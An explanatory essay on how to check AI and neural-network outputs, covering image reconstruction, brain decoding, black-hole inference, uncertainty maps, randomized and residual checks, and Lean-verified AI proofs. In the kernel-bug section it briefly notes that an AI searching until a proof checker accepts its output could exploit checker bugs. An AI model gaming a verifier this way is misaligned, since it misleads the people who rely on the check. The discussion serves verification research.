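Iagaru and colleagues proved that some false detail is unavoidable with any network. Their core argument is that if two realistic images fit the same measurement, a method that returns a single answer must differ from one of them by at least half the distance between the two.

In the two-pixel example, (9, 1) and (1, 9) are about 11.3 (8√2) apart, so any single answer is at least about 5.7 away from one of them. The answer (5, 5) limits the largest possible error to about 5.7. But if real images are never evenly bright, (5, 5) looks unrealistic, and training for realism will push a network towards one of the extremes. Iagaru and colleagues cite earlier work on this trade-off, which suggests that pursuing realistic images raises the risk of hallucination.

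Their result uses the diameter of the set of realistic images that fit a measurement, which is the largest distance between any two of them. If a method's answers are realistic, agree with the measurement and vary little from run to run, it will add false details of up to half the diameter for at least one of these images. It cannot add false details larger than the full diameter. Better training does not change these limits. Researchers can reduce them only by taking better measurements or finding good reasons to rule out some of the images.

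The same work provides a test for a particular detail. To find out whether an accelerated scan could have missed a cyst, a radiologist would take a cyst from another patient's scan, remove the part that the scanner would have registered, and paste the rest into the reconstruction. If the result still looks like a real scan, the measurement cannot show whether the patient has such a cyst.

Iagaru and colleagues tested whether they could change brain images in ways that a scan with simulated eightfold acceleration would not register. They could add a cyst or add and remove blood vessels, and the altered images looked realistic. When they simulated scans of the altered images, a standard network's reconstructions did not show the changes. But when they tried to add a mass from another scan, removing the part that the scanner would have registered distorted it badly, so the measurement does contain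 information about a mass of that kind.

This test requires an exact mathematical description of the scanner, in which *A* is linear, and a person to judge whether the altered image is realistic. Estimating the diameter also requires a large collection of realistic images, and the estimate is too low if the collection lacks some of the images that fit. If every two-pixel image in the collection has a left pixel between 7 and 9, the estimated diameter is only 2.8, but adding (1, 9) would raise it to 11.3. In a collection of more than 16,500 brain images, no two had measurements similar enough for the automatic version of the method to work. It did work on small patches of satellite images, with about 100,000 examples.

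### Pictures from brain activity

In 2023 two teams, Yu Takagi and Shinji Nishimoto in Japan and Furkan Ozcelik and Rufin VanRullen in France, published strikingly realistic reconstructions of photographs that people had looked at in a brain scanner. Each system translated the brain activity into numerical descriptions of the photograph, including features of its caption, and an image generator then turned these into a picture. Such generators can make a realistic picture from a very rough description, so the realism of a reconstruction is poor evidence of how much information came from the brain.

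In *Spurious reconstruction from brain activity* (2024), Shirakawa, Nagano and colleagues traced much of the success to the choice of pictures. Both teams had used the Natural Scenes Dataset, whose pictures fall into only about 40 groups, such as airplanes, giraffes and tennis. The test pictures came from the same groups as the training pictures and often had a similar layout, an overlap that resembles data leakage. A system could do well by working out which group a picture belonged to and generating a typical example.

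When Shirakawa and colleagues tried both systems on a dataset whose training and test categories differed, the images they produced still looked realistic but were much less accurate. The systems produced realistic images even when people had been looking at simple geometric shapes. In another test, the researchers left one group of pictures out of the training data at a time. For many groups, the translation step never correctly identified the missing group.

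The mathematics of the translation step helps to explain this. It used linear regression, which predicts the description of a new picture as a weighted sum of the training descriptions:

*ŷ* = *m*₁*y*₁ + *m*₂*y*₂ + … + *m*ₙ*y*ₙ

The brain activity affects only the weights *m*, so if the training pictures show only airplanes and giraffes, the prediction must be some mixture of their features. There may be no mixture that comes close to those of a ski slope. Shirakawa and colleagues call this "output dimension collapse". In their simulations, predictions for new groups improved as the training data became more varied, so a better choice of training pictures should reduce the problem.

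Shirakawa and colleagues also questioned how Takagi and Nishimoto had chosen which images to publish. For each photograph, Takagi and Nishimoto had generated five images and kept the one most similar to the original. Shirakawa and colleagues shuffled the brain data to remove any information about the photographs, selected images in the same way, and still obtained convincing examples. If a random output resembled the photograph 10% of the time, at least one of five would resemble it 41% of the time.

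The failure on new groups did not show up in one common measure of success, which counts how often the predicted description is closer to that of the true picture than to that of another picture from the test set. The systems often beat the 50% expected by chance even on groups they could not identify. A prediction can be closer to the true picture than to a random alternative and still describe it poorly.

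The teams that built these systems deserve a good deal of credit. Both published their data and code, without which the reanalysis by Shirakawa and colleagues would have been much harder. Ozcelik and VanRullen had not picked the best of five images, and their system captured most of the layout and subject matter of the test pictures when Shirakawa's team reran it on the original dataset. A later report in the field showed images picked at random. Working out from a brain scan which of 40 kinds of picture someone is looking at is an achievement, though a much smaller one than recovering the picture itself.

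The critics build such systems too. They compared the two systems with their own group's method, which gave faithful results on both datasets. The group had collected the second dataset for that method. The critics therefore have an interest in the outcome, but that does not explain the results with shuffled data. They argue that reconstruction can work if a system combines many local features. In an earlier study, researchers trained separate decoders for different parts of the visual field on 400 random patterns of 10 by 10 squares. By combining the decoders' predictions, they could reconstruct letters and crosses that were not among the training patterns.

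### The spin of the Milky Way's black hole

The Event Horizon Telescope links radio dishes around the world. Each pair of dishes measures some of the spatial frequencies of a distant object, but many remain unmeasured, so different images can fit the data. In 2022, the telescope's team published a ring-shaped image of Sagittarius A*, the black hole at the centre of the Milky Way. Makoto Miyoshi and colleagues obtained an elongated shape from the same observations, according to the Royal Astronomical Society's *First picture of Milky Way black hole 'may not be accurate'*. The telescope's team replied in *Response to An Independent Analysis of EHTC Imaging of Sgr A\** that several algorithms with independent assumptions had produced the ring.

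*Deep learning inference with the Event Horizon Telescope III* (Janssen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) used a neural network to estimate the black hole's properties directly from the telescope data, without making an image. Nobody knew the true properties of any black hole well enough to train the network on real examples, so the team simulated hot gas around black holes with different spins and tilts and calculated what the telescope would have recorded, including its errors. The network for Sagittarius A* was trained on 252,000 simulated observations.

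When applied to the real data, the network gave a spin of about 0.8 to 0.9, out of a maximum of 1, with the axis pointing roughly towards Earth. USC Viterbi's *Self-learning neural network cracks iconic black holes* (2025) described the black hole as "spinning near its maximum speed". The result holds only if the simulations are close enough to reality.

The tilt of the axis shows how much such a result can depend on training. The team considered two networks equally good. They differed only in whether they had gone through the training data 50 or 60 times. One gave a tilt of 28.9°, with an error of about 7° either way. The other gave 161.7°, with an error of about 2°. That tilt is equivalent to 18.3° with the gas circling in the opposite direction. Even after this conversion, the two ranges do not overlap, so neither network's error bars covered the effect of choosing one network over the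 other.

Janssen and colleagues point out that the simulated tilts were 20° apart, and that at this level of detail the networks agree on a small tilt. The networks disagreed about the direction of rotation. The team prefers the second network because other instruments have seen clockwise motion near the black hole, so the conclusion about direction depends on those other observations.

The team also trained a network on simulations based on an alternative to Einstein's theory of gravity. These simulations included only non-rotating black holes and tilts of up to 60°, so the network could not have found a high spin or clockwise gas even if the real object had both. Its results matched those of the main networks for the properties that varied in both sets.

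A network's accuracy on simulated data can be misleading too. In *Deep learning inference with the Event Horizon Telescope II* (2025), Janssen and colleagues warn that low errors on such data are easy to achieve, particularly when the simulation is too simple. When they simulated random noise but no other instrument errors, the network's errors fell sharply, even with a tenth as many training examples. They expected such a network to do worse on real observations. Even their main networks gave wider ranges on real observations than on simulated ones, which they attributed to physics missing from the simulations or to gaps between the simulated values.

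Reinhard Genzel, who shared a Nobel Prize for work on this black hole, was sympathetic but cautious. In the Live Science article *'Artificial intelligence is not a miracle cure'*, whose title quotes him, he warned that the poor quality of the data could have biased the result in unexpected ways. Janssen told the same outlet that the data are very hard to handle and that a neural network is "ideally suited" to the problem.

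According to the papers, the simulated observations included realistic instrument errors, so the network could learn to rely on features that survive them, and further calibration of the real data made no visible difference to the results. This partly answers Genzel's worry about data quality, but it does not help with physics missing from the simulations. The team also notes that several other analyses support a high spin and a small tilt, but some of these rely on similar simulations, so their agreement adds less support. The telescope's own earlier analysis agrees with the network on the spin, favouring a value of 0.94, but describes quite different gas. It favoured a value of 160 for a setting that controls the temperature of the electrons, while the network found about 14.

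Astronomers may eventually measure the spin without such simulations. In *The Milky Way's fastest star could expose our black hole's spin*, Sharma describes S301, a star that passes very close to the black hole. The star completes an orbit every 8.7 years, and the black hole's spin may turn that orbit by less than 0.11° each time (文, 2026, *已知最快恒星或能揭示银河系巨型黑洞的自旋*). The team that found the star expects to need about ten years of observations to measure such a small effect.

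### Uncertainty maps

Many reconstruction methods produce an uncertainty map, which works like an error bar for each pixel. A common way to make one is to run an image generator many times on the same measurement and see how much each pixel varies. Pixels that hardly vary appear as certain on the map.

Such a map can give a useful warning. If half of the two-pixel training images were bright on the left and half on the right, repeated runs would give both (9, 1) and (1, 9), and the map would correctly show that both pixels are uncertain. But if all the training images were bright on the left, every run would give something like (9, 1), and the map would show high confidence even when the true image was (1, 9).

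By Bayes' rule, the probability of an image given the measurement is proportional to how well it fits the measurement multiplied by how likely it was beforehand. Images that differ only in the null space fit equally well, so their relative probabilities depend entirely on how likely each was beforehand, which the network learns from its training data. Suppose that in training images with a sum of 10, the left pixel averaged 9 with a standard deviation of 0.5. An accurate map of the network's uncertainty would show 9 ± 0.5 for that pixel. A true value of 1 would be 16 standard deviations away, and nothing in the measurement would reveal the mistake.

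Iagaru and colleagues used handwritten digits to show how stable such a mistake can be. They trained a network to sharpen blurred, noisy images of digits but left every 1, 3 and 4 out of the training data. Given a blurred 4, the network returned a clear 9 that agreed with the measurement to within the noise. The researchers then blurred this 9 and added fresh noise 50 times. Each time, the network's answer was closer to the 9 than to the true 4. Someone who judged certainty by how little the answers varied would have trusted the wrong digit.

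A network trained the same way but without noise restored the first 100 test digits almost perfectly, and it also did well on the digits missing from its training data. Blurred images of different digits are never exactly alike, so without noise the measurement still contained enough information to tell them apart. With noise, the network's choice of digit depended more on the training data, which had no 4s.

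Even when a network gives different answers on different runs, the correct one may not be among them. In a test on satellite images, Iagaru and colleagues altered a detail in a way that barely affected the measurement, then had a generator produce 11 reconstructions. In some cases the reconstructions differed from one another, but none matched the altered image.

Researchers can test uncertainty maps on images whose true pixel values they know. If a map gives a 90% range for each pixel, about 90% of the true values should fall within those ranges. But researchers usually take the test images from the same collection as the training images, so both sets can have the same gaps. The digit network's maps could have passed such a test if the test images had contained no 4s.

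## Checks that use the problem's own equations or logic

In the two-pixel example, a wrong image could match the measurement exactly because many images matched it. When a problem has only one right answer, checking a proposed answer against the problem's equations or rules can be a much stronger test. Checking an answer is often far easier than finding it, so people who could not have solved the problem may still catch a mistake.

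### Checking a matrix product with random numbers

In 1977 the Latvian computer scientist Rūsiņš Freivalds published a quick way to check the product of two matrices (grids of numbers). Multiplying two *n*-by-*n* matrices the ordinary way takes *n*³ multiplications, or a billion when *n* is 1,000.

Suppose a network returns an *n*-by-*n* matrix *C* as the product of *A* and *B*. The tester picks a list *r* of *n* random zeros and ones, multiplies *B* by *r*, and multiplies *A* by the result. The tester then multiplies *C* by *r* and compares the two resulting lists, which must agree if *C* is right. Each trial needs at most 3*n*² multiplications, or three million when *n* is 1,000.

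For example, let *A* have the rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and *B* the rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). The true product has the rows (19, 22) and (43, 50), but the network gives 51 in place of 50. Multiplying the true product by *r* = (1, 1) gives (41, 93), while multiplying the network's grid by it gives (41, 94), so the error shows. With *r* = (1, 0), both give (19, 43), because the column with the mistake is multiplied by zero. Of the four possible lists of zeros and ones, the two that end in 1 catch this error.

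If the claimed product *C* is wrong, *AB* − *C* has a nonzero entry, say in column *j*. Suppose coin tosses have set every entry of *r* except the *j*th. The last toss decides whether the nonzero entry is included in its row's total, and at most one of the two outcomes can make that total zero. A wrong product therefore passes a trial with probability at most 1/2, and passes 20 independent trials with probability at most 1/2²⁰, which is less than one in a million.

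Unlike most checks, this one has a false acceptance rate that can be calculated in advance. That rate applies to every wrong product, however plausible it looks. Even if only one in 1,000 proposed products were right, about 99.9% of those that passed 20 trials would be right.

The guarantee holds only if the tester draws the random numbers after receiving the answer, because anyone who knew that *r* would be (1, 0) could put anything in the second column. The arithmetic must also be exact. If a computer rounds, the tester has to allow small differences, and a small error can pass.

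Similar methods exist for other algebraic problems. Two different polynomials of degree at most 10 agree at no more than 10 points, so comparing them at one random whole number from 1 to 1,000 reveals the difference at least 99% of the time. These methods work because a mistake anywhere in the answer affects most random combinations of its parts. A translation has no such structure, so a wrong word in one line may not affect any other line.

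### Small residuals and large errors

Many laws of physics are differential equations, which describe how fast a quantity changes. A simple kind has the form

*u*′ = *f*(*t*, *u*)

where *u* is the quantity, *t* is time and *u*′ is the rate of change. A network can propose a solution *v*, and anyone can compute its residual, *v*′ − *f*(*t*, *v*), without knowing the true solution.

The largest possible error in *v* depends partly on how strongly the rate of change responds to the quantity itself. A Lipschitz constant *L* limits this response. At any given time, changing *u* by some amount changes *f* by at most *L* times that amount.

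Suppose *v* starts at exactly the right value and its residual is never larger than *r*. The error can then grow in two ways. The residual adds at most *r* per unit of time, and the existing error feeds back into the rate of change, adding at most *L* times its own size. Adding up this growth from time 0 to time *T* gives

error at time *T* ≤ (*r*/*L*)(*e*^(*LT*) − 1)

With *r* = 0.001 and *L* = 1, the error is at most 0.0017 at *T* = 1. The limit rises to about 0.15 at *T* = 5 and about 22 at *T* = 10.

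A solution can have a small residual and still be far from correct. The equation *u*′ = *u* with a starting value of 0 has the solution *u* = 0 at all times. The function 0.001(*e*^*t* − 1) also starts at 0, and its residual, *u*′ − *u*, is 0.001 throughout, but it reaches 22 by time 10. An engineer who saw only the starting value and the residual would have little reason to reject this function.

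But the limit can be far too pessimistic. The equation *u*′ = −*u* has the same Lipschitz constant, so the formula again gives a limit of 22. However, errors in this equation shrink over time, and with a residual of 0.001 the true error never exceeds 0.001. To interpret a residual, one therefore has to know whether the equation amplifies or damps errors.

A mistake in the starting value, like the wrong edge temperature on the heated plate, does not show up in the residual. If *v* starts 0.001 away from the truth, the limit increases by 0.001 × *e*^(*LT*), or 22 at time 10.

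The residual is an even weaker check when the network trained on it. Physics-informed neural networks, which Maziar Raissi, Paris Perdikaris and George Karniadakis popularised in 2019, are trained to reduce the residual at a set of sample points. A low residual at those points shows that training worked, but the formula needs a limit on the residual that holds everywhere.

Take *u*′ = *u* again, now with a starting value of 1. The true solution reaches about 22,000 by time 10. Suppose a network's answer instead drops from 1 to 0 in the first hundredth of a unit of time and stays at 0. Since 0 also satisfies the equation, the residual is zero everywhere except during the drop. A tester who samples 100 random times between 0 and 10 has a 90% chance of missing the drop entirely.

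Real failures are usually less extreme. In 2021 Aditi Krishnapriyan and colleagues showed that physics-informed networks could fail badly on quite simple equations, including one for a pattern carried along by a fast flow. The networks could represent the right solution, but training did not produce it.

Mathematicians can check what happens between sample points with interval arithmetic, in which a computer calculates with ranges of numbers to get a guaranteed limit for a whole stretch of time. Together with a proof that errors stay small, this can show that a true solution exists close to the approximate one. In 2023 Yongji Wang, Tristan Buckmaster and colleagues used a neural network to find an approximate solution in which a fluid's local rate of rotation becomes infinite, and proposed it as a starting point for such a proof.

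These checks do not test whether the network is faster than a conventional program, a claim that often depends on the weak baselines described earlier.

### Lower energies in quantum physics

Quantum physics has an unusual check that can rank two answers when nobody knows the right one. Physicists often want to find a system's ground state, its state of lowest energy. Calculating it exactly is usually impossible for more than a few dozen interacting particles because there are too many possible arrangements. Researchers have used neural networks to represent approximate ground states since Giuseppe Carleo and Matthias Troyer introduced the method in 2017.

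According to the variational principle, no approximate state can have an average energy below the true minimum. Every state is a combination of states with definite energies, and an average cannot be lower than the lowest value in it. Suppose a system's two lowest energy levels are −10 and −6. If a network produces a state with 90% of its weight on the lowest level and 10% on the next, the state's average energy is 0.9 × (−10) + 0.1 × (−6) = −9.6. If another network produces a state with an average energy of −9.8, physicists can tell that this energy is closer to the true minimum without knowing that the minimum is −10.

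This makes it hard to be impressed by a wrong answer, because an elegant but poor state will have a high energy. However, networks estimate the energy from random samples, so an estimate can fall below the true minimum by chance. A comparison between two methods has to allow for this, and both methods must describe the same system.

A lower energy does not guarantee a better answer to every question. Suppose a third network produces a state with 95% of its weight on the lowest level and 5% on the level at −1. Its energy is −9.55, slightly higher than −9.6, although it contains more of the true ground state. It might therefore predict more accurately whether a material is magnetic.

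The principle also leaves open how far an energy is from the minimum. In *Variational benchmarks for quantum many-body problems* (2024), Dian Wu and colleagues proposed a measure called the V-score to help with this:

V-score = *N* × Var(*E*) / (*E* − *E*∞)²

Here *N* is the number of particles or similar units, *E* is the average energy of the approximate state, and Var(*E*) is the variance, or spread, of the energy. *E*∞ is a reference energy that makes the score independent of where the energy scale's zero is set. A lower score is better. A state with one definite energy has no spread, so the exact ground state scores zero.

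In the example, the state with 90% of its weight on the lowest level has an energy variance of 0.9 × 0.1 × 4² = 1.44. With ten particles and a reference energy of 0, its V-score is 10 × 1.44 / 9.6², or about 0.16. A state with 99% of its weight on that level would have a V-score of about 0.016.

Wu and colleagues collected results from neural networks and older methods for many quantum systems. Where they knew the exact energy, lower V-scores generally went with smaller errors. They then used the score to identify systems that have no exact answer available and remain hard for every method. This assumes that the pattern also holds where the errors can't be checked.

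The assumption can fail because states other than the ground state also have a definite energy. A network that settled entirely on the level at −6 would have no spread and a perfect V-score of zero, but its answer would be wrong. Comparing energies would reveal the mistake if another method had found a state below −6, so the two checks work better together.

### Metamorphic testing

Sometimes nobody can check an output on its own, which is known as the oracle problem, but people know how two outputs should be related. Tsong Yueh Chen and colleagues proposed testing such relations in 1998 and called the method metamorphic testing. A tester who doesn't know the sine of 0.3 still knows that it must equal the sine of π − 0.3, so a program that gives different values for the two has a fault.

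Many of these relations come from symmetry. Suppose a network predicts that a molecule has an energy of 30 units, then predicts 34 after the tester turns the molecule on its side. Turning a molecule cannot change its energy, so at least one prediction must be wrong by 2 units or more. The tester can conclude this without knowing the correct energy, but cannot tell from this test which prediction is worse.

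In *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (2023), Lukas Fluri, Daniel Paleka and Florian Tramèr applied this idea to systems that people cannot easily judge. A chess engine that plays far better than any human sometimes gave different evaluations to positions that were equivalent by symmetry. GPT-4 made inconsistent forecasts. In some cases, a model deciding on bail would release a defendant only after the researchers had added a crime to the defendant's record, which shows that something is wrong even if the right decision is unknown.

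Passing a metamorphic test is much weaker evidence than failing one. A program that returned 0 for every sine would pass the test above. If its cosines were correct, it would fail once the tester also required the squares of the sine and cosine to add up to 1. Adding relations makes a test stricter, but some wrong answers may satisfy every relation the tester can think of.

A test also tells us nothing about a network's accuracy if the network cannot fail it. Engineers often build rotational symmetry into networks for chemistry because it helps them learn from fewer examples. Such a network will give the same energy for a molecule in every orientation, even if that energy is wrong. The tester should choose relations that neither the design nor the training was meant to enforce.

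The method could be applied to lost scripts, but it would probably not reject much. If two tablets carry the same passage, a system should translate both copies the same way, but a system that assigned a random syllable to each sign would also pass this check.

### What a Lean proof certifies

Mathematics allows a far stricter check. Hales (2026) explains in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* that a formal proof is one that has been checked exhaustively, down to the basic rules of logic. A computer usually does the checking because there are so many steps. Mathematicians mostly use Lean for this, a language in which they can write both theorems and proofs.

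In an ordinary proof that the sum of two even numbers is even, a mathematician might write that 2*k* + 2*m* is obviously twice something. The proof assistant Lean requires a justification for rewriting it as 2(*k* + *m*). A program called the kernel checks every step and rejects the proof if one is missing or invalid. It applies the same checks whether the proof came from a neural network or a famous professor.

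Writing such proofs used to be slow. Hales reports that the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, on the densest way to stack spheres, took about 20 years of human work. In September 2026 Anthropic announced a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, 13 million lines long, that AI had written in 11 days.

The most prominent example so far is the Riemann hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann put forward in 1859. It concerns the zeta function, which is closely tied to the prime numbers and takes complex numbers (numbers with a real part and an imaginary part). The function equals zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on, and the hypothesis is that every other zero has a real part of exactly 1/2.

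Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof on 20 November 2026 that he had found with Claude. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Maier, 2026) reports that he released no conventional paper, only a four-page note and the Lean code. The code ran to about 17 million lines, far more than anyone could read.

Maier also notes that every year people claim to have proved the Riemann hypothesis, and that almost all of them are wrong. Suppose one claimed proof in 1,000 is right, and expert referees accept every right proof and 1% of the wrong ones. Even with referees this good, only about 9% of the accepted proofs would be right.

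Mathematicians resolved the doubt in about a day. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof after checking four ways it could have failed. Mathlib, the shared library of Lean mathematics, has nearly 300,000 theorems by Hales's count.

| Possible failure | Check |
|---|---|
| The formal statement does not mean the Riemann hypothesis | Experts in Lean and number theory had vetted Mathlib's statement |
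| The code does not compile | Dozens of people compiled it |
| The code proves a different theorem | Two independent programs compared the theorem with Mathlib's statement |
| The kernel accepts an invalid step | Several other proof checkers examined the proof |

Individual mathematicians posted details of checks that others could repeat. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that all 175,187 files compiled, and that a separately written checker called nanoda examined the 1,484,729 definitions and results on which the main theorems depend. The theorems relied only on Lean's three standard axioms, which it accepts without proof. An extra axiom could have made the proof worthless, for example by assuming the Riemann hypothesis itself.

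Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, also confirmed that the proof's copy of Mathlib matched the official one byte for byte. In an altered copy, someone could have changed the definition of the zeta function and proved a statement that only looked like the Riemann Hypothesis.

The certificate lets a mathematician be confident that the Riemann hypothesis is true without yet understanding why. Two days after the release, Rubinstein had a 265-page draft guide to the proof, written with the help of several AI models. It reduced the hypothesis to thirteen simpler claims that it did not yet prove in full.

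### Checking what the theorem means

A computer can confirm that a proof establishes a formal statement, but people have to decide whether that statement expresses what they meant. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) gives an example that resembles Fermat's Last Theorem. Its formal statement is that *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* never equals *cⁿ* when *a*, *b*, *c* and *n* are natural numbers and *n* is at least 3. This is false because Lean's natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

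That mistake would do little damage, since Lean would reject any attempt to prove a false statement. A statement that is accidentally too easy to prove is more dangerous. If someone added the condition that *a* is less than 0, the theorem would apply to no natural numbers, and Lean would accept a very short proof.

For the Riemann hypothesis, this risk was small. Mathlib's statement is short: if zeta of *s* is 0, and *s* is neither 1 nor one of the numbers −2, −4, −6 and so on, then the real part of *s* is 1/2. It excludes 1 because the zeta function has no value there, whereas Lean requires every function to have a value everywhere. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025) had already described a formal statement of the hypothesis in Mathlib, so nobody could have shaped the wording to suit Alpöge's proof.

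Alpöge's release also proved a more general hypothesis about a family of related functions, the Dirichlet L-functions. Artificial Wasteland's *The Twenty Lines* points out that the three statements about these functions came from the release, not from Mathlib, so they needed a fresh reading. Two of them depend on a strict inequality to exclude genuine zeros that the hypothesis does not cover. Rubinstein published the statements with an explanation of why they express the general hypothesis.

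Reading the statement can be much harder in other fields. Xena describes a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a vast theorem about the building blocks of symmetry. The theorem's statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions written by an AI, and Xena reports not having met anyone who claimed to have checked the most intricate of them carefully. The best evidence that the definitions are right is that the proof succeeded, since a wrong definition would probably have made the theorem false. But as the Fermat example shows, a successful proof would not reveal an error that made the theorem easier to prove.

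People may also assume that a Lean file proves more than it does. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 722 papers on 372 open mathematical problems, many with Lean code. Xena counted 290 results with code and found that in around 38 of them (13%), the code did not state the paper's main theorem. One paper presents a proof of an algebra conjecture open since 1960, but its Lean code proves only a corollary.

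OpenAI had never said that the code covered every main theorem. But a reader who knows only that a paper "comes with Lean code" might easily think so, and would then be relying on a machine check of something else. Four days after the release, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) reported in *On mass-produced math* that 42% of the problems had complete Lean proofs, and that nobody had yet confirmed that their formal statements matched the original problems. They were less worried about a result on the zeta function whose statement takes nine lines and uses Mathlib's own definition.

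### Bugs in the proof checker

A kernel is a program, so it can have bugs. In July 2026 Lean accepted a disproof of the Collatz conjecture, a famous problem about a rule for halving and tripling numbers. The disproof was wrong and exploited a bug in Lean's kernel. *Why is it all in the kernel?* (Paulson, 2026) reports that the separate checker nanoda accepted it too. Paulson knew of no case where an independent checker had caught such an error after a proof assistant's own kernel had missed it.

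Such kernel bugs matter more when an AI writes the proofs. A mathematician's honest mistake is unlikely to trigger one, but an AI that keeps trying until the kernel accepts something might, because training and search reward acceptance whether or not the proof is valid.

Lean's developers responded by adding checkers. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) describes one of them, a kernel called con-leche, which comes with a proof that everything it accepts is consistent, provided that standard set theory is. The proof rules out programming mistakes in the kernel, but a fault in the compiler that turns it into a working program could still introduce errors. The developers therefore wrote a second version, con-ron, in a different programming language, so that the same fault is very unlikely to affect both.

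The checks are still partly circular, because Lean's official kernel checked the proof that con-leche is reliable, and Claude wrote both con-leche and the proof of the Riemann hypothesis. But other people wrote several of the checkers that accepted Alpöge's proof, and the new kernels were available by then. The checkers could all be wrong only if the proof exploited a flaw in each one, including two with formal guarantees. That is far less likely than an undetected mistake in an ordinary published proof.

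### Proofs in ordinary prose

Most mathematical proofs, including most by AI, are still prose that experts have to read. Eleven mathematicians set up First Proof to find out how well AI systems write such proofs. In February 2026 they published ten research problems whose solutions they had found but kept secret, and gave everyone a week to try them.

OpenAI ran an unreleased model on all ten problems. The Sociable reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, listed six of the solutions as likely to be correct, based on feedback from experts. *Our First Proof submissions* (2026), which OpenAI posted six days after the attempts, says that the organisers' commentary and other mathematicians' analysis had led the company to believe that one of the six, the solution to problem 2, was wrong. OpenAI still thought that the other five had a high chance of being correct.

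So people who had strong mathematical expertise and advice from specialists were wrong about at least one of six proofs. Six proofs are too few to estimate an error rate, and the number of correct solutions is uncertain because the organisers did not grade this round. Nature also reports that nobody could check whether people had helped the systems. OpenAI acknowledged that its staff had sometimes suggested strategies and had picked the best of several attempts at some problems.

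The organisers tightened the rules for the second round, in June. They ran four systems themselves and sent each of the 39 solutions to at least two expert referees, who did not know which system had written it. *First Proof Second Batch* reports that seven of the ten problems received at least one solution that was flawless or needed only minor corrections. By October the best system had solved nine problems, and each of the ten had a correct solution from at least one system, according to First Proof (2026). The October round also gave wrong answers a negative score, so a system scored higher by leaving a problem blank than by submitting a convincing but wrong answer.

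AI systems have become much better at writing correct proofs, but checking those proofs still takes many experts. Thirty reviewers met for two days to grade the October solutions to ten problems. They had the problem setters' own solutions, which referees checking a proof of an open problem do not have.

OpenAI released 722 papers that same month. The company withdrew three of them for errors in less than 24 hours, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). Leech and colleagues counted 14 others that needed repairs, which they consider normal in advanced mathematics. According to Xena, the three withdrawn papers had no Lean code and failed because of a sign error. A formal check that covered the main result would have caught a mistake like that. However, about 55% of the papers had no code, so three withdrawals from that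 group are not surprising and don't show how much more reliable the papers with code are.

Some mathematicians now wait for formal verification before they announce a result. In September 2026 Tristan Buckmaster's group released three Lean-verified results on fluid motion. Computational Complexity (2026) reports that they held back a fourth because its verification had not finished.

Researchers are also trying to automate the reading of prose proofs. *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026) describes an AI agent that examines a proof one step at a time and accepts the proof only if the agent can justify every step. The researchers tested it on a wrong solution that Aletheia, a mathematics system from Google DeepMind, had given to a First Proof problem. The fatal error was well hidden, but the agent rejected the proof in nine of ten runs. In the remaining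 run, it marked the faulty step as valid at the start and never examined it carefully.

Repeating this check does not give the same assurance as repeating Freivalds' test, in which every wrong matrix product has at least a 50% chance of failing each new trial. The agent's nine rejections were all of the same proof, and it might accept a different wrong proof every time if it did not understand the incorrect step.

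## Testing a method on known answers and on nonsense

Researchers can test the method behind a proposed translation of a lost script on other material where they know what should happen, even though they cannot check the translation itself against an equation or with a proof checker.

### Positive and negative controls

A positive control tests a method on a case whose answer is known, which a sound method should get right. A negative control tests it on data that contain no answer, where a sound method should find nothing. For example, someone with a program for reading undeciphered scripts might run it on Linear B, which scholars can read, and then on random strings of signs.

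In a famous negative control from 2009, Craig Bennett and colleagues put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people and analysed the data in a way that was then common. The analysis found apparent brain activity because it made thousands of comparisons without correcting for those that would look significant by chance. When the researchers made that correction, the activity disappeared.

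A method needs testing on both known answers and nonsense, because one that never claims a discovery passes every negative control, and one that always claims a discovery may do well on positive controls. Suppose a method correctly reads 8 of 10 known scripts, but also reports a successful reading for 2 of 20 collections of meaningless signs. Its estimated success rate is 80% and its estimated false acceptance rate is 10%. By these estimates, the method is eight times as likely to report a successful reading for a readable script as for nonsense.

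A few negative controls provide little evidence about a method's false acceptance rate. If the method finds nothing in *n* meaningless samples, the rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, at 95% confidence. After twenty clean results, it could still be as high as about 14%, and after only one, almost any rate is still possible.

A check on claimed decipherments of the Indus script needs a much lower false acceptance rate than that. Robinson (2015), in *Cracking the Indus Script*, counted more than 100 such claims since the 1920s. The BBC's *A million-dollar challenge to crack the script of early Indians* reports that Rajesh Rao, a computer scientist who has studied the script, gets emails every week from people who are sure they have solved it. The readings contradict one another, so nearly all of them must be wrong. If one claim in 100 is right and a check accepts 90% of right claims,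 its false acceptance rate must be below 0.9% for an accepted claim to be more likely right than wrong. Demonstrating a rate that low takes about 330 negative controls with no false acceptances, which is feasible for a program but not for a person working by hand.

### How much text settles a reading

A wrong reading of a coded text can still produce sensible words, especially when the text is short. In 1949 the mathematician Claude Shannon worked out how much text a codebreaker needs before only one key should fit, a length he called the unicity distance.

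A cipher that replaces each letter of the English alphabet with another has 26 × 25 × 24 × … × 1 possible keys, or about 2⁸⁸, so the key holds about 88 bits of information. A letter could carry up to 4.7 bits if every string of letters made sense, but in real English text it carries about 1.5. The difference, 3.2 bits per letter, is called the redundancy, and it means that only about one in 2^(3.2*n*) strings of *n* letters is sensible English.

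The expected number of wrong keys that turn *n* letters of cipher into sensible English is therefore about 2^(88 − 3.2*n*). With 20 letters that is some 17 million wrong keys, and with 40 letters it is about one in a trillion. The changeover comes where the exponent reaches zero:

unicity distance = key entropy / redundancy per letter = 88 / 3.2 ≈ 28 letters

This assumes that the codebreaker applies one key strictly. If a translator can instead choose among *m* options at every letter, for example to allow for spelling variants or missing vowels, each letter adds log₂ *m* bits of freedom, which must be subtracted from the redundancy.

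| Options at each letter | Redundancy left, in bits | Letters needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.2 | 28 |
| 2 | 2.2 | 40 |
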